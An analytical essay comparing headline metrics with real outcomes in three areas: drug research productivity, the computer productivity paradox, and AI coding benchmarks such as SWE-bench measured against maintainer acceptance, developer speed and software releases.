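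Another common explanation is that researchers found the easy drugs first. Scannell and Bosley object that this risks being circular, since people judge how hard the remaining drugs are to find by what it costs to find them. The explanation may also underrate how difficult the old discoveries were. Scannell puts more weight on competition from generics, which filled about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now fill over 90 percent, often at about a tenth of the original brand's price. A company with a new antidepressant has to persuade doctors and insurers that it is worth far more than several decent old ones, even if the compound itself was no harder to find. However, if the remaining diseases are the ones with poor models, then "harder diseases" and "lower predictive validity" partly describe the same problem.

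Counting approvals is also a questionable way to measure output, because a drug that transforms the treatment of a disease counts the same as one that barely improves on its rivals. A hundredfold fall in approvals per dollar therefore need not mean a similar fall in health gained per dollar. Scannell, who helped to devise the measure, accepts that averages across such different drugs can mislead. Years of healthy life gained would be a better measure, but nobody can calculate it precisely, because doctors take years to learn how best to use a drug, and diagnosis and surgery change in the meantime.

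### Thirty years of warnings

The series falls from its first year, 1950, so the decline began then or earlier. In 1980 Steward and Wibberley asked in *Nature* what was slowing drug innovation, and two years later Weatherall speculated in the same journal about an end to the search for new drugs. These articles warned about output. In 2003 Horrobin came closer to describing the split between the two trends when he asked, in the title of an article, whether modern biomedical research was "an internally self-consistent universe with little contact with medical reality". The 2012 paper then presented both trends together.

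It is hard to say when the drug industry admitted the problem. In 2014 Cook and colleagues published lessons from AstraZeneca's failed projects and noted that managing research by quantity had sometimes backfired. But a company gives up little by publishing an article, and the industry has had no moment like Intel's cancellation of Tejas. No other measure has taken over, either. According to Scannell, the standard financial models for valuing drug projects contain no term for the quality of decisions, so a company that invents a more informative early trial can't use them to work out what the trial is worth.

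Money probably explains much of the delay. From the 1960s until about 2000, research earned excellent returns because profits grew fast enough to cover its rising cost. In the early 1960s the industry's net income was about twice its research budget, but the research budget is now larger.

### Approvals since 2010

The decline stopped around 2010, and Scannell's essay, citing a 2020 paper by Ringel and colleagues, describes a modest rise afterwards. In the more recent interview with Lubroth, Scannell says the number of drugs per billion dollars has "bumped around flat". Even a flat ratio is an improvement, because if the halving had continued from 2010 to 2025, a dollar of research would now yield less than a third as many drugs as in 2010. But annual approvals have roughly doubled, so if the ratio is flat, spending must have roughly doubled too.

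Ringel and colleagues also found that the newer drugs each have fewer eligible patients, partly because more of them treat rare diseases. Scannell takes this as support for the argument about validity. Many rare diseases come from a fault in a single gene, so researchers can identify the patients and build a model with the same fault, which is seldom possible for common diseases. This pattern is the best evidence for the theory so far, since success improved where the models did, but drugs for rare diseases also tend to have fewer cheap competitors.

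Evidence that does not rely on spending figures supports the same conclusion. *The endless frontier* (Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues, 2020) followed 50,150 projects, each pairing a compound with a disease, and counted a project as failing a stage if it had not advanced to the next within four years. Failure rates were lower for stages that began in 2010–2013 than for those that began in 2000–2009, although the change in Phase III was not statistically significant. Failure rates in human trials were still higher than in the 1990s.

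The FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, according to its *Novel Drug Approvals for 2025*. SCI's *The FDA approved these 46 new drugs in 2025* lists 50, 37, 55 and 50 approvals for the years from 2021 to 2024, and the average since 2007 is 38. Half of the 2025 drugs were for rare diseases, by the FDA's count.

Financial returns look less settled. The consultancy Deloitte estimates the yearly rate of return that the largest drug companies will earn on their late-stage projects. In its *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*, that rate falls from 10.1 percent in 2010 to 1.2 percent in 2022 and recovers to 7.0 percent in 2025. Without the GLP-1 drugs for obesity and diabetes, the 2025 figure would be 2.9 percent. The average cost of bringing a drug to market rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025.

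AI is the newest way to raise throughput, and Scannell's concern about it follows from the formula. He told Lubroth that feeding it data from poor biological models "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can ...". He is more hopeful about companies that start from human data or realistic tests and use AI to get more out of them. The IQVIA Institute, a health-data research group, reported early evidence in 2026 that AI-enabled programmes at emerging companies succeed more often, though companies that adopt AI may differ from the rest in other ways. So far, AI has not increased the number of drugs in development. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* reports 22,940 at the start of 2026, a total that has probably been flat for several years.

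## Computers and productivity statistics: a gap that partly closed

Between the early 1970s and the mid-1990s, American businesses bought more and more computing power, while output per hour of work grew at about half its earlier pace. Productivity growth roughly doubled after 1995, which called the apparent stall into question, but it slowed again after 2004.

The headline metric here is the computing power a dollar buys. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) reports that the price of computing power fell more than two-thousandfold in about 45 years. The users are all of a country's businesses, and the outcome measure is productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Multifactor productivity growth is the output growth not explained by extra hours, machines and buildings. Both are crude measures of what computers contribute, because they average over everyone at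 work, including people who never used a computer.

### Solow's remark

In the book review *We'd Better Watch Out*, the economist Robert Solow (1987) gave the puzzle its best-known form: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." He complained that two writers on American manufacturing hailed automation as a revolution but excused themselves from showing that it had changed productivity growth. Solow thought that they, like everyone else, were embarrassed that an apparent technological revolution had come with slower productivity growth everywhere, even in Japan.

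Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew by nearly 3 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 and by about 1.5 percent from 1973 to 1995. It grew by nearly 3 percent again from 1995 to 2004, then by about 1.5 percent until 2019. At 3 percent a year, output per hour doubles in 24 years; at 1.5 percent, it doubles in 47. Triplett, using data that were later revised, gave 2.9 percent before 1973 and 1.1 percent after. Multifactor productivity growth fell even more sharply, from 1.9 to 0.2 percent.

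Why growth slowed around 1973 is a separate question from why computers did not speed it up again. Zvi Griliches, an economist whom Triplett quotes, called the slowdown a problem but "not a computer problem". Computers can hardly have caused it, because they made up less than 1 percent of business equipment and buildings in the early 1970s.

### Mismeasured output

To calculate real output, statisticians divide the money value of sales by a price index. If the index overstates inflation, they understate growth. This matters for computers because, as Griliches found, more than 70 percent of private computer investment went to trade, finance, property and other services, where a unit of output is often hard to define. In Triplett's example, each cash machine transaction cost a bank about half as much as one with a teller, but customers made about twice as many, so the bank saved little. The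 customers gained convenience, which doesn't count as output.

Some real benefits were therefore missing from the figures. But an error of the same size before and after 1973 would lower both growth rates and leave the slowdown unchanged, so mismeasurement could explain the slowdown only if the error had grown. In *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), the economic historian Paul David tested whether it could have grown enough. A government commission had estimated that the US consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. David added all of that to multifactor productivity growth for 1966–1989 and assumed, very generously, that there had been no error before 1966. This raised estimated growth from 0.04 to 1.14 percent a year, still below the roughly 1.4 percent of the preceding decades.

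The hard-to-measure industries had also grown from about 50 to 60 percent of private output. David calculated that this shift explained less than 12 percent of the slowdown in labour productivity. Triplett adds that measurement would have worsened gradually, but productivity growth fell abruptly.

David thought one kind of measurement error might have grown substantially. The prices of new products often fall fastest before statisticians add them to the price index, and computers helped companies launch products more often. David roughly estimated that new products rose from 9 to 46 percent of the products stocked by an average American supermarket between 1975 and 1992. If so, the use of computers made some of their benefits harder to measure. However, many of these products were minor variations on old ones, and David had no estimate of the effect on the whole economy.

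### A small stock of computers

Another explanation is that businesses didn't yet own enough computers to affect national growth much. In standard growth accounting,

contribution to growth = input's share of national income × input's growth rate.

David cites estimates for 1987–1993 in which computer hardware earned 0.9 percent of income and grew by 17 percent a year, while software earned 0.7 percent and grew by 15 percent. Together they added

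0.009 × 17 + 0.007 × 15 = 0.26 points

to annual growth. Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, found that hardware alone added only 0.16 points a year between 1970 and 1992. Computers were still just 2 percent of the stock of business equipment and buildings in 1993. Even if they earned much higher returns than other equipment, their contribution stayed small.

This is the best-supported explanation for the 1980s, but it shows only that computers could not have contributed much, not that they contributed anything. The method assumes that every type of capital earns the same net return. In their later work, Oliner and Sichel calculated that a personal computer in 1997 had to earn 68 percent of its value in a year to be worth buying: 4 percent as a normal return, 30 percent for depreciation and 34 percent for the fall in computer prices. The calculation would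 have included this return in computers' contribution even if companies had wasted their money on them.

About a year before a big pickup in growth began, Oliner and Sichel also forecast that rapid purchases of hardware and software would probably not bring one, because computers would remain a small share of capital.

### From steam engines to electric motors

David had proposed a third explanation in 1990, which was that businesses had to reorganise their work before they could get much out of computers, as factories had done with electricity.

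*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how that happened. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long iron shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

The first large electric motors replaced only the steam engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Later, factories divided their machines into groups, each with a motor and a short shaft, and eventually gave each machine its own motor. Managers could fully redesign the factory only after this last change, because machines no longer had to line up with a shaft.

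Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how late the gains came:

| Year | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1879 | 100 | 100 |
| 1899 | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 322 | 75 |

By 1919, factories had used electric motors for about 35 years, and output per unit of capital had fallen by half since 1879. Over the next ten years, output per hour rose by 72 percent. Factories were changing in other ways too, but David found that the spread of motors on individual machines was strongly associated with this increase.

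A simple model shows why the payoff comes late even if the technology works from the first day. Suppose a new method cuts costs by a share c wherever companies use it, and a share D of production uses it. The average cost is then 1 − cD, and

productivity growth = c × (yearly rise in D) / (1 − cD).

New methods usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and fastest around the halfway point. A method that saves 30 percent and spreads along a typical curve adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth when 5 percent of production uses it, and about 1.8 points roughly 15 years later, when half of production does. The early years would look like a stall in national figures, even though every adopter was saving 30 percent from the start. Slow reorganisation delays the gains further, because adopters save less at first than they eventually will.

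Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of factories' mechanical power in 1899, a share that passed 50 percent in the 1920s. David estimates that computers provided 0.6 percent of the services of business equipment in 1979 and 13.8 percent in 1990, so in the late 1980s they were about as far along as factory motors were around 1900.

Triplett rejected the comparison between computers and electricity because the price of electricity had fallen much more slowly than that of computing. Cheap computers had replaced mechanical calculators long ago, so the most valuable uses came first and each new use was worth less than the last. As a student, Triplett had to wait to use the university's computer, but by 1998 he had one on his desk that sat idle until he needed it. David replied that software had absorbed much of the extra speed. With software included, the price of computer services fell by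 7.9 percent a year in 1987–1993, close to the 7.0 percent for electricity in 1899–1948. He also thought the speed of the change depended less on price than on how hard it was to reorganise everything else.

David's reply is persuasive about the need for reorganisation, but the comparison doesn't show whether or when productivity will rise. He accepted this and warned that the close match between some of the figures was probably a coincidence. The history of electricity shows that a delay of several decades is possible, which is a good reason not to declare a stall early, though it doesn't justify expecting a boom.

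### The revival after 1995

From 1995 to 1999, output per hour grew by about 2.75 percent a year. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, Oliner and Sichel (2000) found that productivity growth rose by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the decade. They attributed two-thirds of the increase to information technology, counting both its use by businesses and greater efficiency in making computers. Solow conceded in a newspaper interview, "You can now see computers in the productivity statistics," as quoted by a reader under Yoram's *Solow's computer age quote*.

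The two parts of that estimate mean different things. Statisticians adjust computer prices for speed and memory, so if a factory makes machines twice as powerful at the same cost, its recorded output doubles. The outcome measure therefore partly includes the headline metric, computing power. A productivity boom in computer factories shows that computers improved, but only data from the rest of the economy can show whether they made other people more productive.

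In *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions*, Robert Gordon (2000) attributed about 0.5 points of a 1.35-point acceleration in productivity growth to the business cycle and the rest to makers of durable goods, including computers. He found no revival in the underlying trend in the other 88 percent of the private economy. Oliner and Sichel had credited computer users with a larger gain, but that part of their estimate assumed that computers earned normal returns.

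Productivity kept growing quickly through the 2001 recession and until 2004, which counts against Gordon's point about the business cycle. His broader doubts have held up better. The revival lasted about nine years, whereas the fast growth before 1973 had lasted a quarter of a century. The gap opened again after 2004, as computers kept improving but productivity growth slowed. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson 2022) reports a slowdown in 27 of the 32 OECD countries examined. In Australia, for example, growth fell from 2.2 to 1.2 percent a year.

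### The productivity J-curve

A newer theory combines slow reorganisation with mismeasurement. When a company adopts a major technology, it also spends money on training staff and redesigning work. These are investments, but national accounts mostly treat them as ordinary costs.

A hypothetical company has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. It buys new software and assigns ten of them to redesign the work, so output falls to 90 units and measured productivity drops by 10 percent. The ten have produced something valuable, but nobody counts it as output. Later, all 100 return to production and make 110 units. Measured productivity rises 22 percent from its low point, which overstates the improvement because part of the gain is a return on the uncounted investment. On a chart, productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a J.

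Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, estimated the investment that accompanied American computer hardware and software but was not counted in official figures. Including it made multifactor productivity 15.9 percent higher than the official level at the end of 2017. In their 2018 working paper, the difference was already 11.3 percent at the end of 2004.

These figures support the idea that official statistics missed something large, but they don't explain the slowdown after 2004. The rise from 11.3 to 15.9 percent over 13 years adds only about 0.3 points a year to growth, while growth in output per hour had fallen by well over a point. Official figures had also understated growth before 2004, so correcting both periods removes even less of the slowdown. The estimates are uncertain because economists have to infer the hidden investment, largely from the stock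 market value of companies that use the technology. Without a separate measure of that investment, anyone can claim that a disappointing technology is at the low point of a J-curve and that its gains will come later.

### What an observer could have checked in 1990

National statistics could not have settled whether computers were raising productivity in 1990. Computers were adding perhaps 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, while ordinary booms and recessions moved the annual figure by more than a point. An observer could have worked out from the small stock of computers that their effect would be too small to see in the national figures, and looked for evidence elsewhere.

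Repeat purchases were one possible sign of whether computers were useful. A company that has used computers for several years knows whether they help, and should buy fewer if they don't. But the evidence was ambiguous. In Oliner and Sichel's figures, computers made up 6.4 percent of business investment in equipment and buildings in 1985 and 6.3 percent in 1990, so businesses were still buying them but not devoting a larger share of investment to them. Some purchases were also hard to avoid, because new software often needed a new machine and suppliers stopped supporting the old one. A better sign would have been companies that tried computers in one department and then chose to extend them to others.

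An observer could also have asked whether companies were investing in the changes that computers required, such as training and new job duties. If the benefits were only delayed, computers should have brought larger benefits to companies that had reorganised. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's *Beyond Computation* later reviewed case studies and company data and concluded that such changes strongly affected the value of computers. It also found that the link between computers and productivity had appeared well before the national revival.

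The best way to tell a delay from a stall would have been to follow early adopters for several years, since their advantage should grow with experience in a delay but stay small in a stall. Someone relying on the studies available around 1990 might well have chosen the wrong explanation, because several had found that computers earned less than other investments. The evidence changed with *Computers and Economic Growth* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 1994), a company-level study. Related work by the same economists found high returns in the late 1980s. Their *Computers and Productivity Growth* followed about 600 large American companies from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, the productivity gains associated with computers were about what their cost would justify. Over five to seven years, the gains were several times as large, as expected in a delay.

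Well-run companies may have bought more computers and also improved for other reasons, although comparing changes within each company removes any advantage that stayed constant. Triplett cites contrary evidence from a 1998 study by Kevin Stiroh, in which multifactor productivity growth fell in industries that used computers heavily, even as they bought more. Gains at individual companies need not add up to gains for the economy, since a stockbroker with a faster computer may only be taking profits from a slower rival.

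## AI coding benchmarks and working software

In 2024, leading AI models could solve at most about a third of the tasks on the best-known coding benchmark. By early 2026, the leading models solved four-fifths. Programmers who use these systems now write far more code, but the number of finished programs they release has grown much less.

The headline metric is the percentage of tasks a system solves on SWE-bench Verified or the newer SWE-Bench Pro. The users include the team that maintains a program and wants code it can keep, and the people who run the program. Several measures track outcomes for these users: whether maintainers accept the code, how long developers take to finish a task, how many new versions they release, and how many people use those versions.

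### From a bug report to a test

Many programmers develop software in public on the website GitHub, where each project keeps its code in a repository. Someone who finds a fault describes it in an "issue". A developer then proposes a fix, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers review it. If they approve, they merge it into the official code. A careful developer also adds tests, short programs that check whether the code does what it should.

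SWE-bench, released in 2023, turns this history into an exam. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, describe how it works:

1. The benchmark's makers find a merged pull request that fixed an issue and changed the project's tests. One example comes from Django, a tool for building websites. Its login code queried the database even when nobody had entered a username.
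2. They restore the repository to its state just before the fix.
3. They pick out two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and passes with the human fix. The second passes on both, and shows whether a change has broken something else.
4. They give the AI system the old code and the text of the issue, but not the tests or the human fix.
5. They apply the system's changes, called a patch, and run both groups of tests. The system solves the task only if every test passes.

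In the Django example, the human fix was two lines that made the login function stop early if the username or password was missing.

Some of the original tasks were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task. It published the best 500 in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

Most of these tasks are small repairs. Brand and Denain report that 87 percent are bug fixes, and that reviewers expected an experienced engineer to finish about 90 percent in less than an hour each. The reviewers expected only three to take more than four hours. Nearly half the tasks come from Django. The score also depends on the scaffold, the software that lets a model open files and run commands. DeepSeek's R1 model solved 33 percent of the tasks with one scaffold and 57.6 percent with another. A rising score can therefore reflect better scaffolds as well as better models.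 Even a perfect score would mainly show that a system can make small, well-described repairs to famous Python projects.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. To find out whether the models or the tasks caused the slowdown, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers checked each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 82 of the tasks (59.4 percent) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

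The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In a task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the issue never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Other tests checked for behavior the task description didn't include. One pull request to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three issues, but the task description covered only one of them and the tests checked all three.

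Those 82 tasks are 16.4 percent of the benchmark. Even if the remaining tasks are sound, a system that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score about 84 percent. The leading systems were already close to that, so their slow gains in score are weak evidence about whether they were still getting better at programming. A benchmark near its ceiling can hide improvement, whereas in the earlier cases the metric kept rising after gains in usefulness had slowed.

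OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that some of the questions or answers were in the models' training data. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required an option with a particular name that the issue did not specify. The model's written reasoning referred to a later version of Django that had added an option with that name.

Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise from 74.9 to 80.9. Contamination was therefore large enough to matter when the leading scores differed by only a few points. Leaked answers may not explain the rise, though, because earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

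To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies about each task, over 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and the fix for one task when given only its identification number, and GPT-5.2 reproduced the Django login fix from a fragment of the complaint. The experiment shows that answers had leaked to all three companies' models, but not how much the leaks raised each score.

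OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and advised other companies to do the same. This was an admission, since OpenAI had helped create the benchmark and used it to track its own progress. But it lost little by giving up a score that had almost stopped rising. Brand and Denain had warned of a high risk of contamination eight months earlier, in June 2025.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI instead recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and published the results later in 2026.

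An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher examined these and classed 200 as broken. Human engineers, five per task, classed 249 as broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the share of broken tasks at about 30 percent and retracts the recommendation.

Some of the flaws lower scores and others raise them:

| Flaw | Usual effect on the score |
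|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the task never mentions | Lowers it, because correct solutions fail |
| The description leaves out a requirement | Lowers it |
| The description points to the wrong behaviour | Lowers it |
| Tests check too little of the requested feature | Raises it, because incomplete solutions pass |

The engineers thought that inadequate tests were the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks, while the AI agents put the figure at 4.1 percent.

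A score of 80.3 percent means 587 solved tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so the top model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Tests that check too little could explain about 69 of these. For the other 36 or more, the model's code must have met the hidden tests' requirements through guesswork or earlier exposure to them. OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, though it was rarer and milder than in the older benchmark.

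The same counts put a lower limit on the real improvement. A rise of 57 points means 417 more solved tasks. At most 249 of these can be broken tasks, so at least 168 must be sound ones, which is more than a third of all the sound tasks. Unless many of the answers to those sound tasks had leaked, the flaws make the size of the gain uncertain but can't account for all of it.

### Patches that maintainers would merge

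Even a perfect test checks only whether code works. Maintainers also care whether others can read it, whether it follows the project's conventions and whether it will cause trouble later. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how much these other requirements matter.

METR recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review patches without knowing which came from AI. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, along with 47 of the original human fixes. The projects had merged all 47 human fixes years before, but the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. Reviewers evidently disagree, or change their minds, about what is good enough to merge.

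METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model that did as well as the human developers would get 100 percent. If maintainers would merge 34 percent of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50 percent. METR assumed maintainers would reject any patch that failed the automated tests, and a small check suggested this was nearly always right.

On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7, which is strong evidence of a gap in level. Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the issue, even though they had passed the tests. The gap was about as large when METR also counted patches that maintainers considered more than 80 percent of the way to acceptable.

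The evidence that the gap was growing is much weaker. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5, so the data fit anything from no difference to about 20 points a year. When METR kept only models that had led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. That result is compatible with a large difference but isn't evidence of one. The trend also varied across the three projects, with the gap widening by 21 points a year in Sphinx, a documentation tool, but seeming to narrow in the machine-learning library scikit-learn.

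The adjustment affects the result. Without it, the gap between test scores and maintainers' scores grew by 15.5 points a year, with a standard error of 4.6. That growth is statistically strong, but the unadjusted gap would also widen for a model that improved steadily from useless to human level, because patches as good as the human ones would score 100 on the tests and only 68 with the maintainers. The adjusted figures are therefore a fairer guide to whether something has gone wrong with the metric.

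Acceptance did not stall on either scale. Together, METR's adjusted and unadjusted estimates imply that test scores rose by roughly 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by roughly 18.

METR does not interpret the level gap as a limit on what the models could do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can revise a pull request after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers worked on old issues without their usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the human fixes. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also well behind the best models of late 2026.

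### Timing developers with and without AI

A patch that needs corrections can save time, or it can take longer to fix than writing the code from scratch. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2 to 39 percent, although the developers had believed AI was saving them time. At the time, leading models could already solve 40 to 52 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified.

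METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026 it reported that the trial had gone wrong because many developers did not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants admitted holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

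The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. On the remaining tasks, the original developers were 18 percent faster with AI and the new ones 4 percent faster, but both uncertainty ranges included a slowdown of 9 percent. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to record. The first trial had paid three times as much, which probably explains some of the refusals.

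The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* to estimate how much the missing tasks might matter. TFD found a speed-up of 6 percent over the whole sample, and of 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. The estimate rose to about 20 percent when TFD assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the ones AI had helped most. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a large effect and did not offer the 20 percent figure as a best guess. The missing tasks could also have differed from anything in the sample.

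The developers' refusals are evidence too. People who turn down paid work rather than give up a tool they have used for months probably find it useful, just as companies' repeat purchases suggested that computers helped. But these developers may value AI because it makes the work more pleasant, and the first trial showed how badly people can judge their own speed.

Later in 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and managers. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive chart of their data. The chart would have taken days by hand, so AI appears to save a lot of time even though the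 chart has little value.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

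Records of what developers submitted avoid faulty self-assessment. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

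The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues in the same month. They estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. The remaining increase reached everyone at once in early 2026. Some of it may also have come from AI, for example through automated reviewing, but the researchers can't tell how much from the data.

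A public target for pull requests encourages developers to optimise for the target, as carmakers did for a test, and a developer could meet it by splitting one change into several small ones. Researchers looked for this and found that the median pull request instead grew from 35 to 61 lines. New features and bug fixes increased at least as fast as routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

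Developers' output rose only about 12 percent when they first used AI, and rose further as they used it more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, although productive people may use AI more. In repositories created since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent. In older ones, the estimate was 12 percent and not statistically significant. This may help explain the slowdown METR found, since the developers it studied worked on mature projects.

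Reviewing became the bottleneck, but the target metric did not capture this. The company's total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as much to check. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

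Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and fixes did not become more common in the two weeks after AI-written changes. But these measures are short-term, and code that nobody fully understands may not cause trouble until someone has to change it. The study also did not measure what customers got from the additional code. He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case, because it had many new repositories and no limit on spending. Its monthly bill for one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and the cost per pull request rose about tenfold.

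### From code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, covering more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compares developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had been active in the same week a year earlier. It follows their work through several stages, including commits (saved sets of changes) and releases (packaged versions for people to use).

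The researchers divided the tools into three generations. Autocomplete suggests code while a developer types. Interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work on a task alone. The table shows how much each generation added after 21 to 30 weeks, as a percentage of the developer's earlier activity.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
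|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 |
| Repositories worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | not measured |

The columns add up to about 180 percent more commits and 30 percent more releases. The comparison is a little unfair because only the commit figure includes autonomous agents. Without them, commits rose by about 145 percent, still nearly five times the gain in releases.

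Some of the drop from lines of code to releases occurs because agents write wordy code, which makes lines of code overstate the work done. But wordiness affects commit counts much less and release counts not at all, and autocomplete shows a similar decline even though the developer approves every suggestion.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model related to Amdahl's law. Each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing and testing, and more of one is a poor substitute for the other. With the values that fit autocomplete best, if the previous stage grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the next stage grows by a factor of

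(0.75/A³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

When A is very large, the first term is close to zero and the result is about 1.59, so even unlimited code would raise the next stage by only 59 percent. For autocomplete, A starts at 3.28 because lines of code grew by 228 percent. Applying the formula repeatedly predicts gains of 54, 30, 19, 13 and 9 percent for the later stages. The measured gains were 51, 36, 11, 14 and 10 percent.

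The model fits the data well, but the researchers fitted two parameters to only five data points, so the result supports the theory only modestly. The model also underestimates the effect of interactive agents at most stages, probably because they help with more than writing code. If future tools also take over reviewing and testing, the gap between commits and releases should shrink.

Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would make any tool look effective. To check, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a popular program that does not use AI. Its adopters made 23 percent more commits in the long run, so this bias could account for at most about a fifth of the 109 percent gain from interactive agents. The figures for releases are less certain. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made 29 percent more releases, but users of the two other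 interactive agents showed almost no increase. Releases also come later than the code that goes into them, so 30 weeks may be too short to see the full effect.

The two studies differ on whether better models helped. Demirer et al. found that output rose sharply among early users of Claude Code after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November 2025. He et al. found no extra gain for AI users after that release, but their estimate is imprecise because few developers at the company were still working without AI by then.

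The last stage is use. New apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, and new Chrome extensions also increased. A long decline in new apps ended in Google's app store, while the number on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, changed little. Yet total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of these stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79 to 86 percent.

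For someone looking for a new app, this resembles a stall, since the supply of apps has roughly doubled but people use new ones no more than before. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or good ones are hard to find. App stores also leave out software that companies write for themselves and improvements to existing programs, which may account for much of the benefit of faster programming.

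### Google DeepMind's two accounts

AI laboratories use their own coding tools heavily, and they want better AI models more than they want apps. Google has publicised the share of its new code that AI writes. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* puts that share at 25 percent in October 2024, 50 percent by autumn 2025 and 75 percent in 2026. The share is a poor measure of progress because it could reach 100 percent even if Google produced no more useful code than before.

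In October 2026, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Its internal index of model capability had kept rising at a steady rate. The Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to extra computing power and investment in the organisation.

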